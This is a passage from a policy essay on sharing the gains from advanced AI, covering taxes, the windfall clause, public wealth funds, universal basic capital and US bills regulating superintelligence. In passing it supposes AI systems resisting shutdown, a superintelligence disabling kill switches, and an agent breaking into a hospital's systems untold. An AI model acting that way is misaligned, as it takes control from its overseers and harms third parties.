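A tax on capital income alone redistributes more when owners have most of the money. In the ten-person example, a 25% tax would raise 237.5 and pay everyone 23.75. The nine small owners would go from 36.7 each to 52.5, the large owner would go from 670 to 527.5, and the Gini would fall from 0.57 to 0.43. Growiec and colleagues note that the payments would have to grow along with capital income for such a tax to keep inequality down after full automation. Someone who cares mainly about poverty could accept a wider range of taxes, because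 even a payment that left a huge income gap might cover food, housing and medicine.

### When owners can move their money

The example assumes that the large owner stays in the country and pays the tax. Capital moves between countries much more easily than workers do, so a country that taxed it when others did not might drive it away. An owner cannot move a finished data centre but can build the next one elsewhere.

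A company can shift its profits to a low-tax country without moving its machines. Suppose an American AI company sells $100 million of services in Kenya and has costs of $40 million. At a 30% tax rate, it would owe Kenya $18 million. If its Kenyan branch also pays $55 million to a sister company in a tax haven for the right to use the model, the branch's profit falls to $5 million and its tax to $1.5 million. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that this income from owning the model stays mobile wherever the servers are. Bringing data centres home would therefore let a country tax the income from the hardware but not the income from the model. Kenya could tax the licence fee as it left the country, but treaties commonly cap such taxes at between a few per cent and the mid-teens. A 10% tax would raise another $5.5 million.

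A 10% tax on the company's sales in Kenya would raise $10 million, and the company could not avoid it by moving its profits or its servers. This is a strong argument for taxing AI where people use it. But local customers might pay much of the tax through higher prices, and the United States might retaliate, as it did when Canada planned its tax on technology companies.

Countries could prevent some of this by agreeing on a common rate. In 2021, more than 130 of them agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. But the United States has already weakened that agreement. In June 2025, after Congress considered a retaliatory tax, the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies from its main parts. The countries that own advanced AI are therefore in the best position to tax it.

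Irwin and colleagues suggest that willing countries tax AI together, and point out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. AI companies accept such rules because they want European customers. A coalition might keep that bargaining power as long as the owners of AI need to sell abroad. But if the owners could eventually get everything they wanted from their own machines, they could stop selling to countries that taxed them.

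## Public ownership and promises to share profits

A government that owned shares in an AI company would receive dividends no matter where the company did business, and it could vote on company decisions. Some AI companies have suggested sharing their gains voluntarily. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a law that would take half their shares.

### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI companies sign a contract now to give away part of any enormous profits they make later. The payment would be set in brackets, like income tax, based on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output. A company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. These rates are illustrative, and O'Keefe and his co-authors doubt they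 are the best ones.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. At that level, the 1% rate would start at about $126 billion of profit, the 20% rate at $1.26 trillion and the 50% rate at $12.6 trillion. A company with $2.5 trillion in profit would owe $11.4 billion at the 1% rate and $247.4 billion at the 20% rate, for a total of about $259 billion.

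| Yearly profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $1 trillion | $8.7 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.5 trillion | $259 billion | 10% |
| $5 trillion | $759 billion | 15% |
| $20 trillion | $6 trillion | 30% |

A payment of $259 billion is more than rich governments gave in official aid in 2024, but it comes to only about $31 for each person on Earth. The brackets also raise much more when one company earns all the profit than when several companies share it. A single company with a profit of $12 trillion would pay about $2.2 trillion, while ten companies that earned $1.2 trillion each would pay only $107 billion in total.

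Promising to share a windfall costs a company little while the windfall is distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise costs the company about $650 million today. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away almost two thirds of that amount in one year. By the same method, if the windfall were five years away and had a 50% chance, the promise would cost $1.4 trillion. A company willing to sign now may therefore refuse once a windfall is closer and more likely.

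Directors of American companies have to act in the company's interest, but courts judge a gift by what it seemed likely to cost when the company promised it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. He later made $5.3 billion from them, but the award was reasonable at the time.

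A shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), accepts that taxes might still be better but gives two advantages of a contract. Its supporters have to persuade only individual companies, not a majority of voters, and the money can cross borders. The clerk in Nairobi could receive something from a windfall clause, whereas an American tax would probably pay her nothing.

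### Whether a company would have to pay

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would try hard to avoid paying. It might move its profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group. They also argue that a company could not avoid the obligation by selling its AI to a buyer outside the clause, because the sale price would itself count as profit. That holds if the buyer pays the full value at once, but the company would owe less if the buyer paid in instalments small enough to keep its profits in the lower brackets.

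The AI researcher Jan Leike doubts that anyone could close every loophole. In *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (Cullen, 2022), he imagines a company with profits of $11 trillion that spends up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a year. That figure is too high, because the company would owe only about $2 trillion under the illustrative brackets at today's world output. But even $2 trillion is 200,000 times the $10 million that the clause's drafters might have, and Leike could find no clear case in which one side had outspent the other by much more than a thousand to one.

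Commenters on his critique replied that the recipients would also have a fortune at stake, and that beyond some point extra lawyers add very little. O'Keefe suggested naming one or a few recipients, so that somebody has a strong reason to sue, and making the company pay their legal costs.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student, raises a more basic problem under English law. Suppose a developer close to a breakthrough breaks its contract by licensing the technology to a company that never signed. A court would normally award damages for what the recipients lost, but a judge might dismiss a share of future windfall profits as "remote speculation". The court could instead order the developer to keep its promise, but English courts won't do that if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would force the developer to break a deal with a buyer who acted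 in good faith.

A developer might therefore find it cheaper to break the promise. If it expects to owe $259 billion, and thinks that spending $1 billion on lawyers would leave it with a 40% chance of having to pay in full, breaking the promise costs it about $105 billion on average. The post recommends promising shares instead of cash, because English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. Handing over the shares before the windfall would be safer still.

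### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. When it began taking money from investors in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured and removed the cap, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Investors had pressed for the change. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, could have cut its planned investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept its old structure.

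The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and received shares in exchange. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued them at about $130 billion and said the Foundation would get more if OpenAI's valuation reached a certain milestone. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion and the Foundation owned roughly 26% of it.

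The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but much worse if it builds a superintelligence and makes far more money. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all under the 100-times cap, so they could receive at most $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid its owners $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and only $2.6 trillion from its stake.

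Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, rejected his claims because he had missed a three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

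Ordinary people, whom OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit, generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose. In the United States that is mainly the job of state attorneys general, and those of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after negotiating conditions. OpenAI's profit cap was a legal arrangement, but it lasted only six years.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI produces. The fund could invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens.

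OpenAI left open where the fund's money would come from, writing only that policymakers and AI companies should work together on how to "seed" it. The source of the money would determine most other things about the fund, including how much it could pay out. At the valuation of October 2025, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $25 billion. If the fund earned 4% a year on that, it could pay each American about $3 a year. The proposal also does not settle who would vote the fund's shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and reports that the company received more than 400 responses.

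Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, is wary of a technology company's motives but finds the plan more ambitious than anything politicians had offered. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, is more suspicious and suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A public fund could help protect them, because a government that held AI shares on behalf of every voter would lose money if it regulated the companies strictly or let them fail.

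Sanders objects that OpenAI's proposal would give people money without letting them refuse anything. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders published his bill, S. 4825, in June 2026. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers used in them, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The Treasury would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year as training became more efficient. Because the bill covers chips and robots as well as software, it would still reach the main owners if income moved from AI models to hardware,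 as Growiec and colleagues expect.

Each company would have to give the fund half of its shares by issuing new ones, not by buying them from existing owners. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, so someone who had owned 10% would own 5%. No cash would leave the company. The requirement would override the company's own rules on issuing shares, and a company that handed over too few would owe enough additional shares to bring the government's stake to 60%.

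Companies with other businesses would first have to split. Alphabet would have 90 days to separate its AI work from the rest of the company, with no shared directors or joint ventures, and the fund would then take half of the AI business. That is very little time to divide a company whose search engine, advertising and cloud services all run on the same AI.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own AI shares, have worked for one of the companies in the previous two years, or join one for five years afterwards. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

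The commission would also elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. It would hold half the votes, just short of a majority, but would usually win because many small shareholders never vote. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this cost the company money, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

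Every year, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Payments would not be automatic because Congress would have to approve the spending, and legislators could argue over the amount each year, as they do in Alaska. The bill also bars the fund from bailing out failing companies.

It opens by declaring that AI draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and must benefit humanity, but the money would go only to people in the United States.

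### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 each

Sanders estimated that the payments would begin at about $1,000 a year per person. That would require a fund worth about $7 trillion, since 5% of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies together would have to be worth about $14 trillion. That is possible if they include the chipmakers, because Nvidia alone reached $5 trillion in October 2025. But the bill averages the fund's value over only one year, so a crash in AI shares would quickly reduce the payments.

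Finding the cash would be harder. Sanders told reporters that the fund would not sell shares and would get its money from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Large American companies typically pay a little over 1% of their market value in dividends each year. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $206 per person.

For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. That is more than the roughly $600 billion of AI-related investment expected in the United States in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The commission's directors could push for larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on data centres and research.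 The $1,000 figure is a reasonable guess at what the public's shares might earn in a good year, but not at what they would pay out at first.

### Objections to the bill

The Congressional Research Service expects companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, and the bill calls the transfer an excise tax on AI activity. Shareholders could reply that no ordinary tax takes half the votes in a company. They might also argue that the transfer is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The commission's independence is also open to challenge, since the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal.

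American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that government stakes would "poison the well of innovation". One part of the bill supports the worry about investment. After the initial transfer of shares under Sanders's tax, a company that sold new shares would have to give the fund one for every share it sold. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. If the data centre adds $10 billion to the company's value, the fund owns $55 billion, the new investors own $10 billion, and the earlier private owners are left with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. The earlier owners break even only if the $10 billion data centre adds $20 billion.

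A company that borrowed the money or used its own profits would avoid this penalty. But a young developer that loses money may struggle to borrow, so the rule would hurt new companies more than established ones. Congress could fix this by exempting shares that a company sells for cash, but the government's stake would then slowly fall below half.

Another problem is that the government would regulate companies whose success it profits from. American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's representatives to lobby for rules that keep out competitors and to win public contracts. It also notes that federal law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but the commission's directors would all have the same goals, so violations would be hard to detect.

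The danger grows as the technology becomes more powerful. The seven commissioners would hold half the votes in every leading American AI company, and four of them could outvote the other three. A president who gained control of the commission would have a say in every American project that might build superintelligence. A Treasury that collected $350 billion a year from AI would also have a reason to keep a dangerous project running.

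Supporters answer that a few private owners already make these decisions without asking anyone. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) write in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the central question is whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They point out that governments own part of Volkswagen and Renault and have used such stakes to limit the movement of jobs abroad. Sanders says his commissioners could block decisions likely to cause widespread job losses and would be accountable to the public. The bill would require them to publish their votes at least every three months.

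These answers are stronger on democracy than on safety. Public directors could stop a reckless launch that private shareholders would have approved, but whether they did would depend on who appointed them. The comparison with car companies such as Renault also understates the danger, because a controlling stake in a carmaker does not give its owner the power to take over a country.

Companies might also try to leave the United States. Under the bill, a company that moved its headquarters abroad would generally still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country. These rules would not stop a founder from starting the next company in London or Singapore, and a Chinese competitor would not have to hand over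 any shares. But once the fund held a company's shares, it would keep them wherever the company went, which is an advantage over a yearly tax.

### The bill's prospects and Trump's plans

S. 4825 has not become law, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless it passes before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

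President Trump likes part of the idea. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under the plan then being discussed, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, while Anthropic was not taking part. Trump said the public would essentially become "a partner". The Congressional Research Service noted that the White House had published no details by July.

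His administration has already made deals for shares in more than two dozen companies, mostly without asking Congress. It demanded 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for a grant, and Wilkins and Tucker report that the stake is now worth five times what the government paid. They support public ownership but criticise how little public debate preceded these deals. Unless a law sets the purpose of the shares, a later president could sell them or use their votes for something else.

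### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital would give each person, instead of the state, shares or a right to the income from them. It is a form of predistribution because it spreads ownership before the income arrives. In one version that Growiec and colleagues describe, large companies would transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so companies would gain nothing by moving their headquarters.

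The payments would grow with the value of capital without any decision by Congress. A basic income financed by a tax on capital could give people the same income, but owners would have a reason to hide their wealth.

Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings. The ten-person economy from earlier shows why. After AI arrives, the economy produces 1,000 a year, each person earns 5 in wages, and one person owns 70% of the capital. Suppose the government takes half of everyone's capital and shares it out equally.

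| | No grant | Everyone keeps the grant | The nine sell theirs to the large owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large owner's share of capital | 70% | 40% | 85% |
| Large owner's income | 670 | 385 | 812.5 |
| Income of each of the other nine | 36.7 | 68.3 | 20.8 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

If the nine spend what they get for their shares, they end up poorer than if the government had done nothing, because it also took half of what they owned before.

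Something like this happened in Russia, where in 1992 the government began giving each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was extreme and many people needed cash, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of buyers built up large holdings.

In Alaska, by contrast, a 1971 law gave roughly 80,000 Alaska Natives shares in new corporations that owned land and money from a settlement with the federal government. They could not sell the shares for 20 years, and Congress extended the ban before it expired, while allowing each corporation's shareholders to vote to lift it. The shares have stayed largely in Native hands. But people born after the law passed received shares only if they inherited them or their corporation's shareholders voted to issue more.

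Under a ban on sales, a family could not sell its shares to pay for an operation or start a business. The government would also have to stop people from borrowing against their shares, since a lender could otherwise end up with the dividends. Inheritance would concentrate the shares again in families with few children. In 1994, the economist John Roemer proposed a compromise in which citizens would receive coupons that they could invest in companies through mutual funds and move between funds, but not exchange for cash. When a citizen died, the coupons would return to the state, which could then give every new adult an equal amount.

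### How much control citizens would have

Trammell and Ho's ranking of the main proposals runs from the least control over capital to the most.

| Scheme | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, because owners decide whether to give |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, but their government is also a shareholder |
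| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends and perhaps votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines, which they could shut down |

A windfall clause is philanthropy that a court might enforce, so it belongs near the top of the table. It is less clear whether the sovereign wealth fund or universal basic capital should rank higher. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give people more influence than they would have as millions of small shareholders who never coordinated. Sanders's commission could replace a company's directors, which a person with one share in 340 million could not do.

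People could also buy voting shares themselves if the government paid a generous basic income. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide shares anyway. People used to living on wages might save too little. A large fund might have lower investment costs, or be able to invest in private companies that small savers cannot. And wide ownership protects people who own nothing, because it makes it harder for a few owners to dominate everyone else. They compare this protection to the American founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect gun owners' neighbours from an oppressive state.

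Shares give their owners control only while courts make companies obey shareholders, but a kill switch on a power station or a robot factory would work without a court. Trammell and Ho accept that such switches could be immensely risky. A hacker might shut down the electricity supply, or a criminal might threaten an owner until she used her switch. The switches would also have to be in place before anyone built a superintelligence, which could probably find a way to disable them.

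## Laws that restrict who may build or release superintelligence

Some legislators want to ban superintelligence outright. Others would let companies keep building powerful AI but require them to get permission before releasing it, limit how fast it improves, pay for the damage it does or publish what they know about its dangers. Such laws mainly prevent harm, but they also affect who gains, because they help decide which companies may sell AI and who pays to make it safe.

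Four proposals in the US Congress, one of which is a ban, cover most of these methods. The other three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Main restriction | Who checks the models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
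| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | A new cabinet department | Introduced in September, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations | Newly introduced in the Senate, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards, power to block, limits on pace | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations and power to block, but no binding safety standards | Independent organisations | Proposed in the House, not law |

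Like Sanders's bill for a public fund, these proposals will have to start again in January 2027 unless they pass before then. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump has resisted recent calls for more oversight, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Banning superintelligence

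In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, as well as Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

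The statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence and lost freedom as well as extinction, but neither of its conditions concerns ownership. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, one company could keep all the profits. The statement also doesn't specify which countries' publics have to agree. If American voters were enough, the girl in Azerbaijan would still face a risk without being asked about it.

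Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new department had written rules and a process for reviewing models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty" and a person up to 20 years in prison, which the summary compares with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

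A ban that worked would protect everyone on Earth, including people who can't vote in the United States. It would harm AI companies' shareholders and anyone whom a superintelligence would have cured. There would be no gains from superintelligence to share.

The pause would help workers less than they might expect, because employers could keep using the models they already had. A young person looking for office work might still not find it. The ban would help workers more, because the bill's definition of superintelligence includes even AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks.

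### Permission before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The White House has also given developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A president can drop such a policy immediately, but only Congress could repeal the act.

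The bills differ over who would test the models. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organisations would verify that a model was safe. If developers chose and paid them, these organisations might have the same conflict of interest as the credit-rating agencies that gave top marks to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The issuers of those securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by placing government evaluators inside the companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, three months before he introduced MONITOR.

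The SAFE AI Act would also have the evaluators test models before a company used them internally. This is important for limiting the concentration of power, because a law that covered only releases would protect customers and the public from a faulty product but still let the owner use a superintelligence internally to get far ahead of everyone else.

The European Union has weaker powers of this kind in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can make them restrict or withdraw a model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing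 a model, so it will often be acting after people have started using the model.

China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, though largely to control what the chatbots say about politics. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to closer monitoring of AI risks. The government plans more AI legislation, but China still has no comprehensive AI law.

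Developers would pay for most of this testing and pass some of the cost to their customers. Taxpayers would probably share the cost of the SAFE AI Act's evaluators. The testing might keep a dangerous model from reaching the people it would have hurt, but it would not entitle anyone to a share of the profits from a model that passed.

### Limits on how fast AI improves

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill that directly addresses the pace of AI progress, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI, require companies to set and follow limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs used to develop them, which could include compute. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

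Limits on how fast capabilities may grow would do more than safety tests to stop one company from pulling away from the rest, because a lead of a few months matters much less when capabilities grow slowly. But if the same limit applied to every company, the law would keep those behind from ever catching up. CAISI could avoid this by limiting only the most capable models.

The idea has some support in the industry. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which responds to that statement, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors,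 but this monitoring would not itself slow development.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before those measures took effect.

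### Making developers pay for damage

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers without being told to, the hospital could make the company pay. Liability is the only one of these methods that moves money from AI companies to the people they harm.

Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. The developer has no financial reason to spend more than $500 million on removing the risk, even though removing it would be worth 20 times as much to everyone else. Congress could make developers buy insurance,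 but insurers also have limited assets.

People harmed abroad might find it hard to collect damages. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, victims sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in the United States. A judge in New York sent the case to India, where the company settled for $470 million. A clerk who loses her job to AI would probably get nothing in any country, because her employer intended the AI to replace her.

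### Making developers disclose risks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the strictest duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model. Developers must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world.

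The law lets each company write its own safety framework, but the state can fine the company for breaking it. This makes the framework closer to binding than a promise would be, although the company can still revise it if it publishes its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

Disclosure places little burden on companies, and the information is useful to legislators and journalists everywhere, including in countries that could never make an American company hand it over. But a company that has disclosed a danger may still release the model, so it is up to others to act on what they learn.

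### Whether licences protect the companies already in front

Licences can make their holders rich by keeping out competitors. New York City fixed the number of its taxi licences in 1937 and added few for decades, and by 2014 the right to run one cab cost about $1 million. AI licences can have some of the same effect even without a limit on their number, because the cost of meeting their requirements can take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with revenue of $40 billion spends 0.05% of it on the test, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million spends half of its revenue.

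Less competition would raise prices for customers in other countries. If an American licensing requirement left only one company in the market, that company could charge the law firm in Nairobi most of what the firm saved by replacing its clerk, and the money would go to California.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence that regulation can favour large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after enforcement began in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms. The market for these services became about 17% more concentrated, because websites mostly kept Google and dropped smaller firms. The GDPR required no licence, so an expensive approval process could have a larger effect.

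A leading AI company's support for a bill is weak evidence of whom the bill would help, because the company might profit from a strict licence that its rivals can't afford or from a weak law that blocks a strict one. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and critics suspected that it wanted to keep competitors out. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it could forestall stronger regulation.

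Requiring government approval also concentrates political power. A president who controlled the regulator could delay models from companies whose owners had criticised him. Evaluators inside every laboratory would give the government early knowledge of the most powerful systems. Judicial review would help, but a company that won in court after a year might already be too far behind its competitors to catch up.

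Supporters of licensing reply that an unregulated race would concentrate power faster. Few companies can afford to compete even without a licence. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, then 10^26 calculations cost about $140 million, excluding researchers and failed experiments. Once AI speeds up AI research, the leader may pull away within months, while New York's taxi owners needed decades to get rich from their licences. A winner with no obligations to a regulator would also be harder to tax or break up.

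Exemptions for small companies can remove much of the burden on start-ups. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and set higher tiers according to how much a company had spent on AI development over three years (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). One of its sponsors said this would let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Obernolte). But calculations used in later substantial modifications counted toward the total, so the Act might also have covered a small firm that heavily retrained a large open model.

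The incumbency argument is therefore a good reason to exempt small developers and keep testing cheap, but a weaker reason to reject licences altogether, because the market for superintelligence could end up with one owner either way. A licence would also let the government ask for something in return. When Norway licenses an oilfield, the state often takes a direct share, paying that share of the costs and receiving that share of the income. Congress could similarly make approval conditional on a windfall clause or a transfer of shares. Hashim and colleagues mention no such condition in any of the three bills they compare.

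### How the laws treat wealth and power

Most of these texts are about accidents and attacks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If AI gradually put millions of people out of work, that would not count, however much they lost. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, left out the words "single incident", according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so damage that built up over time could count. Lost wages still would not, because they are neither injuries nor property damage.

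The ban by Sanders and Casar comes closer, since it covers AI that could plan the overthrow of the US government. But the ban would not stop a company from gaining the same control lawfully, by buying influence or making the government depend on its services. Sanders deals with wealth in a separate bill for a public fund.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists concentration of power among the risks to society that developers may have to consider. The only four risks they must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

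Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI and propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the text at congress.wiki. The bill is unusual in raising the question of ownership, but it would only give Congress a list of options, and nationalisation would transfer control from a few private owners to one government.

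SB 53 contains one small measure for sharing gains, which depends on funding from the legislature. It calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give university researchers and others access to equipment they could not afford.

### The case against these laws

The best evidence that requiring approval can lead to deaths comes from medicine. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide. Her refusal spared most American families the severe birth defects that the drug caused in about 10,000 children elsewhere. Congress then made approval much stricter in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Drug research was also becoming less productive in Britain, though less sharply,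 so the American law was probably only part of the cause of the decline.

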